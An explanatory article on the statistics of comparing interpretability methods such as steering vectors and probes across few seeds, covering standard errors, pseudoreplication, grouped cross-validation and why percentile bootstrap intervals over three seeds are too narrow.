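# Statistical reliability of few-seed comparisons in interpretability experiments

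## Steering, probing and the statistics of a comparison

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. Two of its standard tools for language models are steering, in which a researcher alters the model's internal state to change its behaviour, and probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property from that state. To show that a new variant of either tool is an improvement, researchers usually run it and an older method a few times each, often three to five, on anything from ten to a few hundred prompts, and report that the new one scores higher. But scores vary from run to run because each run involves random choices, and they also depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Researchers therefore need statistics to judge whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance.

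### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates until the model can use it to predict the next token. The vectors at these intermediate stages are the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, each activation contains 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Steering and probing both rely on the observation that some directions in this space correlate with recognisable properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

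To find such a direction, a researcher collects examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. For a cheerful style, these might be pairs of replies to the same prompt, one cheerful and one flat. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, subtracts the second from the first, and averages over all pairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the formula for the steering vector $v$ as

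$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the activation for the reply in pair $i$ that shows the behaviour, $a_i^{-}$ the activation for the reply that does not, and $N$ the number of pairs. An early method, Activation Addition, used a single pair. Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. The averaging helps because any one pair also differs in length, wording and much else, and over many pairs these accidents partly cancel. They never cancel completely, so a different draw of pairs gives a slightly different vector. The examples need not come in pairs at all: Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, describe the common version in which one averages the activations of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts separately and subtracts one mean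 from the other.

As the model generates text, the researcher adds the vector $v$ to its activations at the chosen layer, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Too low a strength leaves the behaviour unchanged, and too high a strength degrades the text.

Steering can be scored in several ways. If each test prompt has two candidate answers, one can read the model's preference from its logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) subtracts the logit of the other answer from that of the desired one, averages this difference over a test set at several steering strengths, and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope measures how strongly the model responds to the steering vector. Free-text replies have to be graded. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026),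 in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, had steered models reply to 10 instructions for each concept and asked a second language model to grade from 0 to 2 how well each reply expressed the concept. A simpler measure is the percentage of prompts on which the behaviour appears. In all these schemes, an evaluation item is a prompt or question on which a method receives a score.

### Probes

Probing leaves the model's behaviour alone. The researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier to them, usually a logistic regression:

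$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in the activation $h$, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this form on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers. The probe takes the activation at the last token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

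A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples almost perfectly even if it has learned nothing general, so only its score on examples outside the training set shows whether it generalizes. Many researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat with each part as the test set in turn. Related examples must stay in the same part. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes many closely similar activations from each chain of reasoning, so it divides the data by question to avoid testing a probe on a chain used to train it. Cho and colleagues also divided their data by question.

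The score may be accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It is safer than accuracy when one label is rare. In one of the two models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, only 17% of the examples were positive on average, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 83% accurate. Cho and colleagues' probes reached between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models.

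Steering and probing scores also both need a random baseline, which is the score the same procedure gets when its informative part is replaced with something random. For example, *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) includes a probe with shuffled labels for every task. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined the two tools by training a probe, scaling its weights to length one and using the result as a steering vector.

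### A difference of six points

Suppose a researcher compares two methods, A and B, for building a steering vector for a target style. Both methods start with a random draw of contrasting examples. A seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines the draw. "Seed" can also mean the run itself, so "three seeds" means three complete runs with fresh random choices. The researcher tries both methods on the same three seeds and the same 100 prompts, and scores each run by the percentage of prompts that the steered model answers in the target style.

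| Seed | Method A | Method B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| 2 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Mean | 66 | 60 | 6 |

A beat B on every seed, and A's worst run beat B's best. But each was run only three times, A's advantage more than doubled between the first run and the third, and we don't know what a fourth would have shown. A few standard terms help make the question of whether A is better precise.

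The **standard deviation** measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. Method A's scores differ from their mean of 66 by −4, 0 and 4 points. The squares of these differences add up to 32. Dividing by 2, the number of values minus one, gives 16, and the square root is 4 points. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for method B.

The **standard error** is the standard deviation that an estimate, here the mean, would have if the whole experiment were repeated many times. Method A's mean was 66, but another three seeds would have given a different mean. For independent runs, the standard error is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for A it is 4/√3, or 2.3 points.

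People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. With twelve seeds instead of three, A's standard deviation would probably still be somewhere near 4, because single runs would vary as much as before, but its standard error would fall to about 1.2. Someone who plans to build and use one steering vector needs the standard deviation, which describes how far that vector may land from the average, while someone who wants to know which method is better on average needs the standard error. With three seeds, the estimate of the standard deviation is rough, and so is the standard error calculated from it.

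In a **paired comparison**, both methods share the same seeds or items, and the researcher takes the difference within each pair, here 4, 5 and 9 points. If a draw of examples happens to suit both methods, it raises both scores, and the shared increase cancels in the difference. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and their mean has a standard error of 1.5. Treating the six scores as unrelated would give the 6-point difference a standard error of 2.5. Pairing lowers the standard error here because the scores of A and B tend to rise together from seed to seed; when two methods' scores do not, pairing helps little. Gao and colleagues gave all their methods the same split of the data within each seed, so their comparison is paired. *MemEye* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents that handle images, pairs by item, taking the difference between two methods' scores on each question.

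The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that the claimed effect is absent, in this case that the true average difference between A and B is 0 points. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, suppose two other methods disagree on ten prompts and one of them wins nine. If each were equally likely to win any given prompt, the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be 22/1,024, so p is about 0.02. The probability that the methods are equally good is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible a difference was beforehand.

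A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Guérand and Nguyen report one for how much better a new kind of steering vector separates harmful from harmless prompts than the plain difference of means does. Across five seeds, the average gain was 0.0092, with an interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119.

**Coverage** is how often the intervals a procedure produces contain the true value. If a thousand teams repeated an experiment and 800 of their "95%" intervals contained the true value, the coverage would be 80%. With only three seeds, some popular intervals have coverage well below their stated level. So before putting an interval around the 6-point difference between method A and method B and checking whether it includes zero, one has to know which kinds of interval are reliable with so few runs.

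### How papers report such results

Method A's result could correctly be reported as 66, which gives no idea of the uncertainty; as 66 ± 4, where the 4 describes the scatter of single runs; or as 66 ± 2.3, where the 2.3 describes the precision of their mean. The second seed alone could correctly be reported as 66 with an interval from roughly 57 to 75, which describes what might have happened with a different set of 100 prompts.

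Papers often report scores without any measure of their spread. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe in words the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large set of rarely active components. Its main table gives one score per method. In one layer of the model Gemma-2-9B, the new method leads its strongest rival by 46.13 to 40.00 on one measure but only by 77.33 to 77.00 on another. The table gives readers no way to judge whether the second lead would hold in a rerun. Averaging over seeds does not solve this if the paper leaves out the spread. Bao and colleagues averaged over three seeds when they compared choices of which prompt tokens receive the steering vector, but their table shows only the means, and for the smallest model the best choice beats the runners-up by 0.70 to 0.69.

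How much a single run can mislead depends on the kind of experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a model), results from different seeds of one configuration spanned 7.7 percentage points, while the largest effect under study was 6.3. The range may not be the same for steering vectors, which involve far less training, but a researcher has to run more than one seed to find out.

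The next format is a mean followed by "±", which has different meanings in different papers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it for the standard deviation over three seeds. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), whose "probes" are of a different kind from those above, uses it for the standard error over five seeds. One of its entries is 0.745 ± 0.008, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.018. A reader who took 0.008 for the standard deviation would underestimate the spread between single runs by more than half. According to the conference checklist reproduced in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a paper on steering, authors should state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error, and which source of variation they capture, such as the data split or the initial weights.

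Guérand and Nguyen avoid the ambiguity by printing the five values, their standard deviation (0.00218), the standard error (0.00097) and the interval. With the individual values, a reader can see that one of them, 0.01271, lies 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, although they write that all five lie within one. The error does not change their conclusion.

Other papers compute intervals over items. Most use a bootstrap, which means drawing items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recomputing the score, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) resamples questions this way and states that its intervals exclude run-to-run variation. *MemEye* gives a similar warning about its language-model judge.

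Even among intervals over items, the choice of what to resample can change the result. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made Qwen 3 14B call the intended software tool in 78% of 210 test cases. The interval is 72 to 83% if the analysis treats each case as a separate observation, but 57 to 95% if it also accounts for which target tools were selected, since there were only 15.

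A few papers report on both seeds and test items. In *Stability of In-Context Learning*, a study of how many worked examples a prompt needs, Wang and Xia (2026) report means over five seeds and use a bootstrap over test queries for the point at which accuracy levels off. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a bootstrap over 100 harmful prompts for the rate at which a model refuses them. For one condition, it also repeats the training five times from the same steered model, with refusal rates of 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.16. Their standard deviation, 0.011, estimates how much the rate varies between training runs when the test prompts stay the same. Only the bootstrap estimates how much the same model's rate would vary with new prompts.

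## What a seed changes and what counts as an independent observation

Two papers that each report three seeds may have varied different things. The seed might determine which examples are used to compute a steering vector, or only the order of a probe's training data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studies which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry out a task, and one of its seeds determines only which random heads serve as a comparison. The spread across seeds reflects only the variation from whatever the seed changed.

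### What can differ between runs

The table lists the main sources of variation in steering and probing experiments. In greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Source of variation | Does a new seed usually change it? | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Almost never | A whole pretraining run |
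| Sparse autoencoder | Only if the researcher trains one instead of downloading it | A long training run on activations |
| Probe | Yes, but with logistic regression the effect is tiny | Seconds or minutes |
| Examples behind a steering vector | Often | A few hundred short passes through the model |
| Split into training and test data | Often, along with the probe's starting weights | Refitting the probe |
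| Evaluation prompts | Rarely | Collecting new prompts, or almost nothing for a bootstrap over the old ones |
| Sampled outputs | Yes, except under greedy decoding | Generating the replies again |
| Automated judge | Rarely | One more call to the judge per reply |

Pretraining is by far the most expensive step to repeat. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced an open suite of models for studying how language models learn, trained each model once because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, with new starting weights and newly composed training batches, but stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of computing power. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size, but two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, and runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions. Differences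 between runs can be much larger. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight runs of one ordinary recipe produced five good models, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three bad ones, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Someone who had trained only the model at 21.6 might not have noticed a problem.

Sparse autoencoders take less compute to retrain, and the features they learn depend heavily on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the starting weights and found that just 30% of the features in one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds.

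A new seed may change almost nothing for a logistic regression probe. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, point out that training such a classifier is deterministic once the training set is fixed. They also trained transformers with 100 seeds each, and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. So any noticeable spread that a paper reports for logistic regression probes probably comes from the data split.

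Agreement between seeds can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes over three training seeds. Accuracy ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 for one Gemma model but was 0.625 on all three seeds for one Llama model. Every accuracy in the paper's table is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. With 48 items, an accuracy of 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.07 from the choice of items alone.

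One seed often controls several things at once. The three-seed replication in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) redraws both the data split and the probe's starting weights, so the spread includes variation from both but doesn't separate their effects. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes varying both together as the usual practice and contrasts it with a design that keeps one split and varies only the training. The distinction can matter a lot. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) held out the last fifth of a shuffled list of problems, but each domain had only 5 to 10 problems, and two of the three seeds happened to hold out the same ones. Results from those two seeds differed by 1.5 points, which was training noise. The third seed, which held out other problems, differed by 11.0 points. The three seeds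 covered only two splits, and their spread understated the true variation.

Experiments usually use the same evaluation prompts for every seed, and results can vary more or less between prompts than between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the choice of 1,000 test items implies an error of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Many steering experiments involve no training, so the prompts probably matter more than the seeds.

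Sampling replies at random adds noise, but often less than the choice of prompts does. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) split up the variance of scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.27 between repeated replies to the same question. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.39 and 0. A researcher who can generate 500 replies therefore usually learns more from one reply to each of 500 prompts than from five replies to each of 100.

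Judge models' verdicts also vary, even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judge models, all served through one cloud platform, graded the same replies ten times. On one benchmark, the verdict flip rate (how often verdicts on the same item changed) was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of this noise averaged out over the benchmark. With Gemini as judge, no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed in ten runs. But noise in single scores can be considerable, and it made up 44.7% of the variance in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used 50 trials per question.

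Using more prompts doesn't average out the effect of the choice of judge, because a lenient judge is lenient on every prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that changing the judge model could shift leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found that five judges between them ranked three different models first on MT-Bench. If the same judge grades both methods in a steering comparison, constant leniency cancels in the difference, but a preference for something that only one method produces, such as longer replies, does not.

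### The claim decides what to repeat

No experiment can redraw everything in this list, and most claims don't require it. The comparison of methods A and B from the previous section is an example.

To claim that one particular vector steers one particular model, a researcher needs to resample only the prompts, because the vector and the model are fixed. To claim that method A builds better vectors than method B for that model, the researcher also has to redraw the contrasting examples. Neither claim requires a new pretraining run. A claim that A is better for language models in general requires testing other models, and drawing more examples in the first model is no substitute. If the claim is that a certain way of pretraining produces models that are easier to steer, each pretraining run counts as one independent observation.

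Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability researchers mostly aim at general claims but lack principles for generalizing from the one or two models they study. To see what carries over between nearly identical models, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine pretraining seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every model, but in the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A researcher with only one of those models could have reported the timing and the layer with equal confidence, even though only the timing was consistent across seeds.

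Few developers release more than one pretraining run, which makes differences between seeds hard to study. Trott argues that the question still matters, and that Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, offer somewhere to start. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) analyzes attention heads mostly in two Pythia models, and a follow-up repeats part of that analysis on nine seeds of the smaller one. But small models may not behave like large ones, and for most models in use, multiple runs don't exist. In that case it seems better to make a claim about only the model studied, which is often interesting enough. Many people use Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and a finding about that model alone is useful to them.

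Many repetitions of a step that takes little compute cannot replace a few repetitions of one that takes a lot. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) shows this with an invented example. Suppose that pretraining a small model gives 100% accuracy 10% of the time and 0% otherwise, for an average of 10%, and that a large model always reaches 20%. A researcher pretrains the small model twice and then fine-tunes each copy many times. There is a 19% chance that at least one copy is perfect, which would make the small model look better than the large one. More fine-tuning runs don't reduce this chance, because they all start from the same two pretrained copies. Real pretraining varies much less than this, as the paper notes, although *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a test on which accuracy varied over a range of nearly 20% with the pretraining seed.

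### Pseudoreplication

Counting related measurements as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run. The packets all share one network layout and one seed, so they count as one repetition of the experiment, and a standard error calculated by dividing by the square root of a million is far too small. The guide advises reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

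How much this matters depends on how similar the related measurements are. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an approximation for the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent measurements that would carry the same information:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (\bar{m} - 1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of measurements, $\bar{m}$ the average number from each independent unit, and $\rho$ the correlation between measurements from the same unit. The formula gives $N$ when $\rho$ is 0 and the number of units when $\rho$ is 1. For 600 stretches of brain recordings, with 20 from each unit and a correlation of 0.6, it gives 48. The wider interval given earlier for the 210 test cases in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* is about what 18 independent cases would produce.

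Treating repeated measurements of the same trained run as independent can turn a null result into a significant one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, planned to analyze 90 pairs of scores for each model, but some were two readings of the same trained run. The paper estimates that counting all 90 overstated the sample size about tenfold. With the correct count, the average difference between methods was the same but no longer statistically significant.

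Interpretability studies can add data without adding prompts, because a model can produce any number of replies to one prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. For some of its measurements, counting each reply separately would have made the sample look more than a hundred times larger.

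### Tokens from the same response

Probing studies often treat the activation at every token as a separate example, which gives them a lot of data from a few texts. One researcher tested how independent such examples are. The researcher had R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 50 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and saved the layer-10 activation at every token, more than 10,000 in all. The researcher then trained a logistic regression to identify which response a token came from, given only that token's activation, using ordinary five-fold cross-validation with the tokens of all responses mixed together. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A random forest reached 65%.

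So nearly all of a response's tokens can be recognised as coming from that response. Suppose someone trains a probe on the same activations to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. All tokens of one response have the same label, and ordinary cross-validation puts tokens from nearly every response in both the training part and the test part. The probe can therefore predict the test labels by learning to recognise the 50 responses and memorising the label of each. It could score well above 50% even if the labels had been assigned to the responses by coin toss.

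Grouped cross-validation prevents this by putting all tokens of a response in the same part. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) explains that ordinary cross-validation can misjudge the error when training examples are related to one another differently than they are to the new cases. The mixed split correctly measures how well the probe does on further tokens from the same 50 responses, but people want to know how well it does on a new response. The right group depends on the claim, so a probe meant for new questions needs a split by question, like those in the previous section.

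Grouping tokens by response makes the test fair, but the probe can still learn the peculiarities of individual responses during training, which may make it worse. There are also still only 50 independent units, so a confidence interval for the probe's accuracy should resample responses, not tokens. A quick alternative is to keep only one token per response.

### Pairs that share models

Shared members are harder to notice when the data consist of pairs. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool built for one model, such as a steering vector or a probe, also works in another. The study fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's and used it to carry the tool across. It then measured recovery, which is the carried tool's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own tool. The 11 models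 form 110 ordered pairs of source and target, so the sample looks large even though each model appears in 20 of the pairs.

But each model belongs to 20 of these pairs, so one unusual model affects all 20. With the map fitted only on ordinary questions, average recovery for steering the model to refuse ranged from 12% to 81% depending on the target. The ten pairs that share a target are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence about models in general.

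The researchers therefore resampled models. Each round of their bootstrap draws models with replacement and weights every pair by how often its source and target came up. If a model isn't drawn, all its pairs drop out together. They also calculated ordinary intervals that resample pairs, and the intervals that resample models were two to three times wider:

| Tool, with a map fitted on ordinary questions | Mean recovery (%) | Resampling pairs | Resampling models |
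|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal steering | 54 | 47 to 59 | 37 to 70 |
| Choosing correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77 | 73 to 80 | 69 to 85 |
| Choosing correct answers, ARC | 16 | 2 to 30 | −23 to 46 |

Resampling models instead of pairs changes the conclusion in the last row, which covers a set of science questions called ARC. Two models failed as targets there because their own tools barely worked, which left 90 pairs. Resampling pairs suggests that some of the benefit carries over, but resampling models shows that possibly none does. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the interval from resampling models, which is 2.5 times as wide, corresponds to about a sixth as much data, or 15 independent pairs instead of 90.

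Even the wider intervals may be too narrow for a claim about all language models. Nine of the 11 are Llama, Qwen or Gemma models, three of each, and models from the same family have a lot in common. On ARC, average recovery was 45% within families and 11% across them.

The study also used five seeds. Each seed redrew the prompts that defined the tools, the extra prompts in some of the maps, the training split for the general map, and the random control directions. The models, the evaluation prompts, and the list of valid targets stayed the same. A few conditions, including the one that removes the refusal direction from the model, had only one seed. For refusal steering, the five seeds gave mean recoveries between 53% and 55%. An error bar based on these means would have been narrow, but it would have reflected how much the choice of prompts matters for these particular models and been a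 poor guide to how well the method would work on a twelfth model.

Comparing the five seeds revealed one mistake. In the original run, the researchers formed small sets of reviews for the sentiment probe by taking the first ones on the list instead of drawing at random, and these were all positive. This caused an odd bend in one curve that did not appear with the other four seeds.

To check that the effects came from the tools, Armstrong and colleagues compared them with three controls of equal strength: a random direction in the target, a random direction orthogonal to the target's own, and a random direction from the source model passed through the general map. The third tests whether the map alone could produce the effect. For refusal steering, the controls recovered at most 1%. These controls don't replace the intervals, because a tool can easily beat random directions in these 11 models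 while its average performance in other models remains quite uncertain.

### If the pipeline is deterministic

Some researchers see no need for seeds because their experiment gives the same result every time. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) and *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), both on steering, use greedy decoding so that random sampling can't change the output. This is a good reason to use it, because any difference between a steered and an unsteered run on a prompt then comes from the steering.

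The average difference may not be the same on other prompts. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) makes this point about its own greedy-decoding results. A bootstrap over test questions gave intervals of about ±6 percentage points on benchmarks with 229 and 254 questions. The differences between methods were too small relative to these intervals to support firm claims of significance.

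*WinDOM* (2026) studies models that operate graphical interfaces. Running the same trained model three times on different GPUs gave exactly 278 correct answers out of 510 each time, and retraining it with three seeds moved the score on this test by only 0.4 points. The paper's conclusion that training is the only source of variance in its numbers is right for these 510 items, but a different set of 510 would have given a different score, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, several times the spread between seeds.

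Running a deterministic pipeline with five seeds does not produce five observations. Wang and Xia set their five seeds in every software library, but under their default protocol only the bootstrap and any subsampling of the data are random. Without subsampling, the five runs would have the same score. Conversely, greedy decoding rarely makes every seed irrelevant. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, lists seven seeds, and greedy decoding makes only one of them irrelevant.

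Greedy decoding can even make results less stable. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) trained a reasoning model with several seeds. The spread across training seeds was 0.4 to 1.0 points with four sampled answers per problem, but 2.7 to 9.6 points with one greedy answer, because greedy decoding often made this model repeat itself endlessly.

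One seed is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, defends a single-seed measurement of EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up text generation, on the grounds that the result varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures. It rightly rules out this argument for differences between training runs, because the spread between prompts in one run can't be used to predict how a second training run would turn out.

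A steering vector, like a trained model, can be just one of many that the same method could have produced, even if no random number went into it. Suppose a researcher averages over a fixed list of 100 contrasting pairs and decodes greedily. There is no seed to change, but a different 100 pairs would have given a different vector. To find out how much the choice of pairs affects the result, the researcher can draw new pairs from a larger pool, or resample the 100 with replacement, then rebuild the vector and run the test again.

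## The bootstrap interval across seeds and why it is too narrow for few seeds

For a claim about how methods A and B compare on a fixed set of 100 prompts, the independent observations are the differences on the three seeds: 4, 5 and 9 points. Many machine-learning papers would bootstrap these differences to put an interval around their average. The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error and seems to need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But with three seeds, a "95%" bootstrap interval typically contains the true difference only about 75% of the time.

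### The percentile bootstrap on three differences

The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap:

1. Draw $n$ differences at random from the $n$ observed ones, with replacement, so that some may appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, usually 1,000 to 10,000.
4. Sort the means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The smallest and largest means left are the ends of the 95% interval.

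With three differences there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ordered resamples, all equally likely, so one can list them instead of drawing at random. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, do this for the numbers 0, 1 and 5. For 4, 5 and 9 the list is:

| Differences drawn, in any order | Mean | Number of ordered resamples | Share at or below this mean |
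|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 3 | 14.8% |
| 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 3 | 25.9% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 1 | 29.6% |
| 4, 4, 9 | 5.67 | 3 | 40.7% |
| 4, 5, 9 | 6.00 | 6 | 63.0% |
| 5, 5, 9 | 6.33 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 4, 9, 9 | 7.33 | 3 | 85.2% |
| 5, 9, 9 | 7.67 | 3 | 96.3% |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 1 | 100% |

The lowest possible mean, 4, makes up 3.7% of the resamples. Discarding the lowest 2.5% therefore leaves some 4s, so the lower end of the interval is 4. The upper end is 9 for the same reason. The 95% interval is therefore the range of the data, 4 to 9. A 99% interval would be identical, because it discards even less. This happens with any three different numbers.

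This interval excludes zero, but a researcher who concludes that one method is better whenever that happens would be wrong 25% of the time, instead of 5%, if the two methods were equally good. Suppose the differences vary continuously and symmetrically around zero. Each difference is then positive half the time, so all three are positive with probability 1/8 and all three are negative with probability 1/8. In both cases the range of the data excludes zero, and the researcher wrongly reports a difference.

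Wang and colleagues prove a general version for the mean of normally distributed data. The coverage of a percentile interval is at most $1 - 2^{-(n-1)}$, which is 50% for two observations, 75% for three, 87.5% for four and 93.75% for five. Choosing a higher confidence level can't raise this limit, because a mean of resampled values never lies outside the data. (The same count limits how small a p-value some tests can give with three seeds.)

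The t interval can extend beyond the data. It is the mean plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from the t distribution:

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 6 \pm 4.30 \times 1.53$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $t_{n-1}$ is the multiplier, which is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten, and close to 1.96 for a very large number. The resulting interval is −0.6 to 12.6 points. It is 2.6 times as wide as the bootstrap interval and includes zero, so based on these three seeds, A may be no better than B.

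### Two causes of narrowness

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains why the percentile interval is too narrow for small samples. One cause is that the bootstrap treats the observed values as if they were the whole population. The squared deviations of 4, 5 and 9 from their mean sum to 14. The usual variance estimate divides this sum by $n - 1 = 2$, because values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Resampling in effect divides it by $n = 3$. This makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, so here it is 1.25 points instead of 1.53.

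The other cause is the multiplier. When the resampled means follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of them extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the center. That multiplier would be right if the standard error were known exactly, but three runs can happen to fall close together, which makes the estimated standard error far too small. The t interval uses a larger multiplier to allow for this, and the percentile bootstrap makes no such adjustment.

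Hesterberg calculates both effects for several sample sizes. The table's row for three observations and its last column follow from the same formulas.

| Observations | Standard error, relative to the correct one | Normal multiplier, relative to the t multiplier | Misses on each side (should be 2.5%) | Width, relative to the t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.456 | 12.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% | 63% |
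| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% | 91% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% | 96% |

With five seeds, the 95% interval misses the true value about 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. These figures use a normal approximation to the bootstrap, but simulations of the actual bootstrap give similar results. For five normally distributed observations, Wang and colleagues found that the 95% percentile interval contained the true value 83.8% of the time. Its average length was 1.45 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for the t interval.

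With many seeds, the bootstrap interval is only slightly too narrow. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares methods on 50 paired seeds with a percentile bootstrap. That interval is only about 3% narrower than a t interval, so the choice between them makes little difference.

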